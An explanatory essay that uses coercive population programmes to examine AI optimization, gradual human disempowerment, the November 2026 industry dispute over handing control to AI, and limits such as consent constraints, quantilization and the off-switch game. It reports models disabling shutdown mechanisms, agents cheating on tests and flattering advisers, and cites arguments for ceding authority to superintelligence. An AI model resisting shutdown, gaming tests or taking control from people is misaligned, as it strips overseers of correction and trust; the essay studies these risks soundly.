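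China's leaders relaxed the one-child policy because they came to worry about a shrinking workforce and the cost of caring for the old. If machines did most of the work, a shortage of young people would hurt the leaders less, and they would have less reason to change course. But AI could also have given them accurate figures sooner. The birth planning commission rejected the low fertility rate found in the 2000 census because it threatened the commission's existence. An AI system whose existence didn't depend on the policy might have reported the rate plainly, provided that the commission didn't run it.

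### Why institutions serve people at all

This dependence of leaders on ordinary people is central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They think economies and governments broadly serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. They think this need may matter more than voting, and that its importance is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

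In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Firms have to pay people for their work, and people spend that money on what they want. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, wages would stop supporting this spending. Past technology replaced people at particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and they moved to other work, but AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work.

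The same argument applies to governments. Suppose harsh birth rules make people so angry or unhappy that they work and spend a fifth less. A state that collects 90 percent of its revenue from people would lose 18 percent of its total revenue. If AI companies supplied 90 percent and people only 10, the same rules would cost the state 2 percent. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments tax their citizens little and can buy the support of the army and the elite, so they have less need to listen to anyone else.

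Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. If the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would no longer go hungry for lack of work. But the state would no longer rely on its citizens for support, and they would depend on it for their income. A government that wanted more births could threaten to cut off that income, and most families would have nothing else to live on.

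This could happen even if every AI system did what its operators asked. A tax office could use AI because it finds more fraud, a court because it clears cases faster, and an army because its rivals already have it. People could gradually lose influence over all of these institutions. In the milder version of this future, people are rich and safe but have little say. In the worse one, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can pay more.

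The history of population programmes only partly supports this argument. Romania's leaders forced women to have children because they needed workers. In China, millions of peasants starved even though the leaders needed them to grow grain. Needing people's labour did not stop these governments from treating them terribly, but it did give rulers a reason to stop before everything collapsed. After the famine, China's government took a much smaller share of the harvest, which it would have had less reason to do if it hadn't depended on its farmers.

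### Would people let it happen?

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power once states no longer need their labour, but finds little reason to think everyone would. It argues that some people would still own companies, land and shares, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. Governments could tax any income AI systems earned. Heads of state and company bosses would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. Its rough guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a few people seizing power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

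This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It is much less reassuring about population programmes, because the people who ran them kept their power until the end. If a handful of leaders control the AI systems and no longer need anyone else, they can make a birth policy as harsh as they like.

The reply also assumes that powerful people will want the truth, but in 1959 Mao punished Peng Dehuai for telling it. The same notes later describe a more worrying future in which competing companies sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down the danger, because customers prefer them.

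The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but they worry that politicians will turn to AI systems to decide which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in gradual scenarios each harm makes the next one worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people form movements, argue about what a technology means and sometimes reverse it. The record of birth programmes supports this. In 1984, Chinese villagers forced the government to relax the one-child limit, even though it had every advantage over them except numbers.

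But those villagers could push back partly because the government needed local officials to enforce the rules, and those officials had to live among them. Jedlička is surely right that AI will provoke conflict. Ordinary people may have a better chance of winning if it starts early, because they have more bargaining power while employers and governments still need them.

### Would a system that knew this history do better?

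A capable AI system could read every history of these programmes, predict that villagers would riot and that parents would stop vaccinating their children, and look for gentler methods. China's experience gives some grounds for hope, because the government could have met its population target for 2000 with later marriage and a two-child limit. A better planner might have found this out in 1980, and would then have had no reason to choose the more brutal policy.

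Romania is a harder case because its decree probably did raise lifetime births, while voluntary measures have usually had small effects. A system whose only goal was to raise births could study this history and conclude that force works. It could also forecast resistance and avoid it by leaving alone the villages most likely to riot and pressing families who had nobody to speak for them.

Knowing about a harm prevents it only if the planner gives the harm some weight, and ignorance was not the main problem in the past. Liang Zhongtang told Chinese officials that many rural families would find a one-child limit unthinkable, but the officials went ahead with it. Similarly, on a smaller scale, many of today's AI agents that cheat on tests have already identified the shortcut as a problem.

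### Power, prejudice and optimization

Another objection is that optimization was never the real cause of these failures. India's police raided a Muslim village, Peru's programme fell hardest on Indigenous women, and American states sterilized people they considered unfit. Dutch mathematicians worked on the same population equations as Song's team without hurting anyone. On this view, the mathematics is harmless, and the lesson for AI is to prevent tyranny and prejudice.

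Power explains a great deal, but the targets mattered too. In India, quotas set how many people officials had to find, while prejudice and the weakness of the victims helped determine whom they took. A schoolteacher who needed 20 cases had a reason to threaten parents even if he had nothing against them.

A system without prejudice could make similar choices. A fine of €100 a month may change the mind of a couple living on €1,000 a month but hardly affect one living on €10,000. If a ministry asks for the most births at the lowest cost, the system will put pressure on the poor because it works better on them. Similarly, the five-year limit in Britain's liver score put young patients at a disadvantage without any prejudice against them.

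### The cost of refusing

Declining to use a capable AI system can also harm people. Many children would have died if governments had refused to plan vaccination programmes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the present-day example of self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers but still meet resistance. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that because people are often selfish and incompetent, refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI "could be a grave mistake".

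A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that an AI system in charge of world health would save an extra million lives a year. If it were tested for ten years first, 10 million people would die who could have been saved. But if handing over control too soon could lock in a mistake that killed a billion people, waiting would save lives on average as long as it reduced the chance of that mistake by more than 1 percentage point. If people could correct the mistake after it had killed 10 million, waiting would make sense only if it prevented an almost certain disaster.

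The case for moving quickly is therefore strongest where people can reverse a decision. It is also stronger when the task has a clear purpose that nearly everyone shares, as smallpox eradication did. That campaign took extensive planning but required no permanent authority over anyone, and it ended once the disease was eradicated.

### How fast could a handover happen?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They also see existing institutions as a source of stability, though one that needs serious reform.

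The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives evidence of this delay. It finds that in many fields where mistakes are dangerous, organizations use decades-old AI methods. They have good reason to be careful. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

This kind of caution depends on who suffers the consequences of a mistake. Hospitals are slow partly because they answer for patients who die. Australia's welfare department put the burden of proof on the people it accused, and it used very simple software to send out false debt notices for years. A government that wants to force up the birth rate may likewise feel little need for a clinical trial. Military leaders face an even stronger temptation to abandon caution, since rejecting a weapon that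 works faster than any human operator can look irresponsible.

Some organizations are already adopting AI quickly. The AI company Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 90 percent of its code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). A ministry would probably take longer, because a software company can test code immediately and undo its mistakes. Even a delay of decades would help only if people used the time to set limits.

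### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies quarreled publicly over whether people should ever hand over such decisions. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard in October against what he called the "silent consensus", the belief in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society. Ball said that people in the industry share a feeling that this outcome is inevitable, not an agreement that it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his argument that anyone who held this belief five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now. Ball also admitted that he might be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people.

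The writer Ruxandra Teslo described one such believer in November. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), an employee of a large AI company says he sees no option except rule by an AI that he hopes will be benevolent. He does not want this outcome, but he is more afraid that everyone might die.

On 25 November, the news site Axios reported a stronger view inside Anthropic. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), some employees think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to *superintelligent* systems, which would far surpass human intelligence. Supporters of this view argue that once AI systems are demonstrably better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, keeping control from them would be irrational, and perhaps immoral.

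Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to hand AI the decisions that lives and safety depend on, although society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps following human values. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

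Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security, just as a more efficient autocracy would not justify giving up democracy. He said that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted humans to supervise AI systems that help build their successors.

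Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject, although Castro says Amodei cited essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight.

Executives at rival companies have called for people to stay in charge. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" to position themselves without changing what they build.

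The company leaders largely agree in public that AI should not govern. They disagree more about who can be trusted to act on that principle. None of their statements shows what an employee or a company would do if a superintelligent system offered to save millions of lives.

Amodei's distinction is also hard to apply to programmes governments already run. A system that offers a liver to the patient with the highest score is completing a task. But if its formula counts only the next five years, it also gives no value to the later decades of a young patient's life. A democracy would normally want people to decide how much those decades are worth.

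## What limits keep large-scale optimization correctable?

Governments have already tried to limit population programmes by agreement. At the Cairo conference in September 1994, delegations from 179 states adopted a plan that put the needs of individual women and men ahead of demographic targets, according to the United Nations (2024). They agreed that in family planning "any form of coercion has no part to play". Under the text, a government may still aim for a higher or lower birth rate, but it should not turn that aim into recruitment quotas for clinics. The delegates did not think they were giving up much, noting that most schemes to change fertility with rewards and penalties had achieved little and that some had backfired.

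The Cairo agreement was not legally binding, and a government could adopt its language without observing its limits. *How law legitimized and later recharacterized forced sterilization in Peru* describes how Peru's 1996–2000 programme combined the agreement's language of reproductive rights with numerical sterilization targets.

### India after the targets

After its 1976 sterilization campaign, India had more reason than most countries to give up family-planning targets. It tried doing without them in a few districts, then abolished them nationwide in April 1996. Srinivasan (1998), in *Population Policies and Programmes Since Independence*, notes that nobody had properly assessed the trial.

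In November 2014, doctors at sterilization camps in Chhattisgarh operated on 137 women, 13 of whom died. One doctor had operated on 83 women in about five hours, according to a Financial Times commentary reprinted by Gulf News. Officials were still pursuing targets, which they called "expected levels of achievement", and health workers earned money for each woman they recruited.

Targets were probably not the only cause of the deaths. Five people who had not had the operation also died after taking Ciprocin, an antibiotic used at the camps, so bad tablets may have killed some of the women too. But pressure for numbers helps explain why one doctor would work at that speed. Other camps had similar faults. At a school in Bihar in 2012, a surgeon sterilized 53 women in two hours, on desks and by torchlight. A state inquiry called the camp a success apart from some expired medicine. Devika Biswas,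 a health rights activist, investigated the camp herself and took the case to India's Supreme Court.

In September 2016, the Supreme Court of India concluded in *Devika Biswas v. Union of India* that an "informal system of fixing targets" for sterilization seemed to exist, although the central government said it had set no targets. The court counted 363 deaths from sterilization between 2010 and 2013. *Effectiveness of a quality improvement intervention to increase adherence to key practices* puts the number of women sterilized in public facilities at nearly 3.5 million a year, which implies three or four deaths per 100,000 operations if the states reported every death.

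Far more women were poorly informed. In interviews with 749 women sterilized in one district of Rajasthan, almost 88 percent said nobody had told them about possible complications, failures or side effects.

The court told the central government to end the camps within three years and to report annually on deaths and the inquiries into them. It left targets to the "good sense" of the states. Reported deaths had fallen while the case was under way, from 140 in 2014–15 to 113 the next year, though the government also gave a figure of 89 for the second year. The court's scrutiny and public shock at the deaths in Chhattisgarh may each have contributed to the fall.

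### Voluntary family planning in Matlab

The best evidence on what a programme can do without force comes from Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh. Researchers already kept detailed population records there because they had tested cholera vaccines in the area. From 1977, female health workers regularly visited homes in one group of villages, offered women a choice of contraceptives and helped with side effects. They later added vaccines and other care for mothers and children. Families in neighbouring villages had only the ordinary government services.

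| | Programme area | Comparison area |
|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive use, 1984 | 46% | 16% |
| Deaths before age five per 1,000 births, 1985 | about 150 | about 200 |
| Deaths before age five per 1,000 births, 1995 | about 75 | about 120 |

These figures come from *Comprehensive review of the evidence regarding the effectiveness of community-based primary health care*. Joshi and Schultz (2013) estimate in *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health* that fertility in the programme villages fell by about 17 percent.

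Barham and colleagues' *Thirty-five years later* (2021) followed 1,820 of the women into later life. Lam's summary of the results, *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women's health* (2021), reports that women in the programme area had 0.5 to 0.7 fewer births each but slightly worse health in later life. One likely reason is that more of them became overweight. Their children gained much more, with the average child from the programme area doing better on cognitive tests at ages 8 to 14 than about 65 percent of children from the comparison area.

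Lam explains that Matlab was not a randomized experiment in the usual sense, because the programme villages formed a single block, although the programme and comparison areas looked very similar at the start. Miller and Babiarz (2016) describe it as a randomized experiment in *Family Planning Program Effects*. The programme also combined contraception with child health care, so the gains in child survival cannot all be attributed to smaller families.

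The Matlab programme had a modest effect on births. Bangladesh's fertility rate fell from 6.9 in 1970 to 2.0 in 2019, far more than the programme could explain. In the long-term studies that Miller and Babiarz reviewed, family planning programmes accounted for 4 to 20 percent of the fall in fertility when they had a clear effect. Such a small effect would disappoint a government that wanted to lower births quickly, but the programme did well if its aim was to help women have the number of children they wanted and to keep those children alive.

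### Consent as a constraint

Suppose a health ministry has to choose between two family planning programmes that cost the same.

| | Voluntary programme | Programme with quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Years of healthy life gained | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| Operations without consent | 0 | 200 |
| Score if each of those operations costs 20 years | 9,000 | 8,000 |

If the ministry weighs lack of consent against health gains, it has to decide how many years of healthy life to subtract for each forced operation. The voluntary programme scores higher if the ministry subtracts 20 years, but the quotas score higher if it subtracts fewer than 15. The quotas also score higher with the 20-year deduction if new equipment raises their gain from 12,000 years to 14,000, because 14,000 − 200 × 20 = 10,000, which is more than the voluntary programme's 9,000. An official who exaggerated the quotas' benefits by a fifth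 would get the same result.

If consent is a constraint, the ministry rejects quotas that people haven't consented to, however large the benefits. This matters more as the planner becomes more capable. If consent is only weighed against benefits, a system that searches through millions of plans is more likely to find one whose benefits, real or mistaken, outweigh the lack of consent.

In a programme with 100,000 operations, some nurse will probably pressure a patient. If a constraint required the ministry to guarantee that this would never happen, the ministry could not run even a voluntary programme. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between minimizing the total number of rights violations and refusing to commit them yourself. On the second view, the ministry must not order or reward forced operations, and must act when it finds one, but it may still run a clinic where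 an employee might break the rules.

Few people think consent should be absolute. Many accept that a health service may isolate someone with a dangerous infection, because that person could directly harm others. How many children someone has does not endanger others in the same way, though a planner worried about pensions might claim that it burdens them.

Officials also need some way to check consent, and whatever they check can become a proxy for it. In a case the Indian judges cited, a woman arrived at a Hungarian hospital for a caesarean, and the hospital had her sign a consent form she did not fully understand. The surgery, which included sterilization, was over 17 minutes after her admission. A UN committee found that Hungary had violated her rights. The Indian court now requires a doctor and a counsellor to certify that they have explained the operation, and it wants patients to have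 about an hour to change their minds. These steps make consent harder to fake, but a clinic with a quota could still produce the certificates without real consent.

### Stopping at good enough

A rule about consent addresses a harm that people have already recognized, but not harms the designers never thought of. In the worst case, a system drives everything missing from its objective to the lowest possible level. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit how strongly a system optimizes its objective.

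The simplest limit is to stop at a result that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing* in the 1950s. A ministry might ask for any plan that vaccinates 90 percent of children rather than the plan that vaccinates the most. If India's states had stopped at the central government's sterilization target in 1976, doctors would have performed about 4 million fewer operations.

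Someone still has to know where to stop raising a target. In the earlier clinic example, patients do best when the target for vaccination is 5 units of effort, but a target of 9 is worse for them than neglecting vaccination.

A good-enough target also does not rule out bad ways of reaching it. Vaccinating every child by force would meet the 90 percent target. A system told to make sure of reaching 90 percent also has a reason to keep optimizing, because a plan that is 99.9 percent certain to succeed beats one that is 99 percent certain.

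### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, *quantilization*, in 2016. The system starts with actions that people might ordinarily take, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the top fraction.

Suppose a ministry collects 1,000 vaccination plans from district health officers. One of them achieves high coverage through hidden threats and has the highest score. A system that maximizes the score is certain to pick it. A quantilizer that picks from the best tenth has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. In general, if q is the fraction it picks from,

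expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary plan.

With q at one tenth, the expected harm is at most ten times that of a plan picked at random from the whole collection. This holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or has thought of that kind of harm.

The protection depends on how safe the ordinary plans are. If they came from Indian districts in 1976, the highest-scoring tenth might all involve force. Small risks also add up. A system that made 100 separate choices, each with a 1 in 100 chance of picking a harmful plan, would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. A quantilizer also cannot invent a better plan than those in its collection, so the ministry loses some of the benefit it wanted from a capable system.

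In work presented in 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan developed a related idea, which is to penalize an AI system for moving too far from a trusted way of acting. Chatbot developers already do this by comparing the system's individual choices with the trusted ones. Laidlaw and colleagues found that it usually works better to compare the situations the system ends up in. An insulin controller, for example, could make small changes to each dose that add up to a dangerous blood sugar level. They tested the method in simulations of insulin treatment, traffic and pandemic policy, and in chatbot training. The method requires a trusted way of acting, which a ministry might not have for a new kind of policy.

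### A system that is unsure what people want

Designers could also give a system a reason to accept correction. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017, a system is designed to do what a person wants, but it has incomplete information about what that is. Suppose it assigns a plan a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. The person knows which value is correct.

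| What the system does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carries out the plan without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Proposes the plan and lets the person stop it | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The system does best by leaving the off switch alone, since the person will use it only when the plan is bad.

But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, the value of asking falls to 6 − 10e, which is better than acting alone only if e is below 0.4. In this example, the system has a reason to defer only while the person is less likely to be wrong than the system is. If it were 99 percent sure of its plan, it would do better by ignoring a person who was wrong 2 percent of the time. A system that was wrongly confident would also ignore the person.

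The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. In a paper presented in 2025, Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that a system with private information may do best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the system defer less. This is a serious problem for a ministry where the official in charge sees only a summary of the millions of medical records that its AI system reads.

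Today's chatbots do not calculate the value of their off switches in this way, and their training does not guarantee that they will accept correction. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told not to interfere with the mechanism. The set-up was artificial and companies have since replaced those models, so the tests are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how common it is now.

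Even a system that always accepted correction would not protect people from a coercive government. In the off-switch game, the person who can switch the system off is also the one it helps or harms, but in a birth programme an official would probably control the switch.

### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, including by public officials. One ban covers *social scoring*, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A ministry would probably break this rule if it used AI to rate how willing couples were to have children and cut the housing benefits of those with low scores.

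The ban still allows some scores, such as one a hospital uses to decide who needs a transplant. It also does not stop a government from being just as harsh without AI. Romania, for example, taxed people for being childless without needing to score them.

The Act also requires risk checks, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including those that decide who gets public benefits. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay on 29 June, according to its *Timeline*, and the National Law Review reports that the change took effect on 27 July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

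It is too early to tell whether the Act prevents much harm. It would probably not have covered Robodebt, whose central step was a simple average that officials had specified themselves.

### Appeals and court cases

A right of appeal lets people correct mistakes that an agency has missed or ignored. But it helps only those who know something is wrong and have time to contest it, and under Robodebt a successful appeal did nothing for anyone else.

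A lawsuit against a whole system can do more than a challenge to a single decision. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union brought the case, so it did not depend on people finding out that SyRI had flagged them. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI did not adequately protect privacy, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

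Courts can also be part of the problem, as the highest Dutch administrative court was in the childcare benefits scandal.

### Pilots with stopping rules

A pilot limits how many people a mistake can hurt, if someone is willing to end it, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. Medical researchers also often decide in advance which results would make them stop. In 2002, researchers ended a large American trial of combined hormone therapy about three years early because breast cancer cases had crossed a preset limit. Millions of women were already taking the treatment, and many then stopped. Later research suggested that the risks are lower for women who start soon after menopause, so some of these women probably went without a useful treatment.

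A small pilot can miss a rare harm. If nobody is hurt in a trial of 1,000 people, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 30,000 people harmed in a programme for 10 million. Pilots are also poor at catching slow harms; a five-year trial of Germany's spruce forests, for example, would have looked like a success.

### Expiry dates

A policy with an expiry date ends unless politicians renew it. If China's one-child policy had needed a public vote to continue after ten years, its supporters would have had to defend it when fertility was already close to replacement level. They would probably have won anyway, because China was a one-party state.

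The United States has some experience with expiry dates on surveillance powers. After 2001, Congress gave the intelligence agencies a temporary power that they used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed it several times with little change. Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection in 2013, and when the power next expired, in June 2015, Congress passed a law to end the practice. The expiry date forced Congress to make a decision, but it made little difference until the public knew about the bulk collection.

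Good programmes can expire too. In 2021, the United States temporarily gave most parents monthly payments of up to $300 per child, but Congress let them lapse at the end of the year. By a Census Bureau measure that counts such benefits, the share of children in poverty rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022. Other pandemic support ended at about the same time, so the end of the payments explains only part of the increase.

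### Independent statistics

Appeals, pilots and expiry dates work better if someone outside the programme measures its effects. The state government responsible for the camp in Bihar, for example, also gave the first official account of it.

Interviewers for India's national household survey ask sterilized women whether anyone told them that the operation was permanent. Woskie (2022), in *Rethinking Health System Accountability to Patients*, used the answers of more than 180,000 women to study how often clinics had failed to get informed consent. Over 95 percent of the women rated their care highly, whether or not they had received the information they needed, so a ministry that measured only satisfaction would have found almost nothing wrong.

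### When limits cost lives

Limits can also keep people from help that would have saved their lives. In 1985, about 50 more children per 1,000 died before the age of five in Matlab's comparison villages than in the programme area. Nobody had taken services away from the comparison families, and without a comparison group the researchers could not have known how well the programme worked. But the difference in services lasted 12 years and became harder to justify as the evidence grew.

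A stopping rule can shorten such delays if it covers success as well as failure. In December 2006, researchers in Kenya and Uganda ended two trials early because circumcision had roughly halved men's risk of catching HIV. They then offered the operation to the men in the comparison groups.

Stopping a program can be deadly if nobody plans how to restart it. In July 2018, two babies in Samoa died after nurses mixed a measles vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. The vaccine was not at fault, but the government suspended it for months. Coverage was already low, and many parents had lost trust in vaccination. A measles outbreak the next year killed 83 people, most of them young children, in a country of about 200,000. The government then made vaccination compulsory and sent teams from house to house.

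Careful testing can sometimes be fast. In March 2020, British researchers began randomly assigning hospital patients with COVID-19 to different treatments. By mid-June, they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and that hydroxychloroquine, which several governments had promoted, did not help. A birth policy would take much longer to test. The first births would come at least nine months after it began, and it would take decades to find out whether women had more children over their lives.
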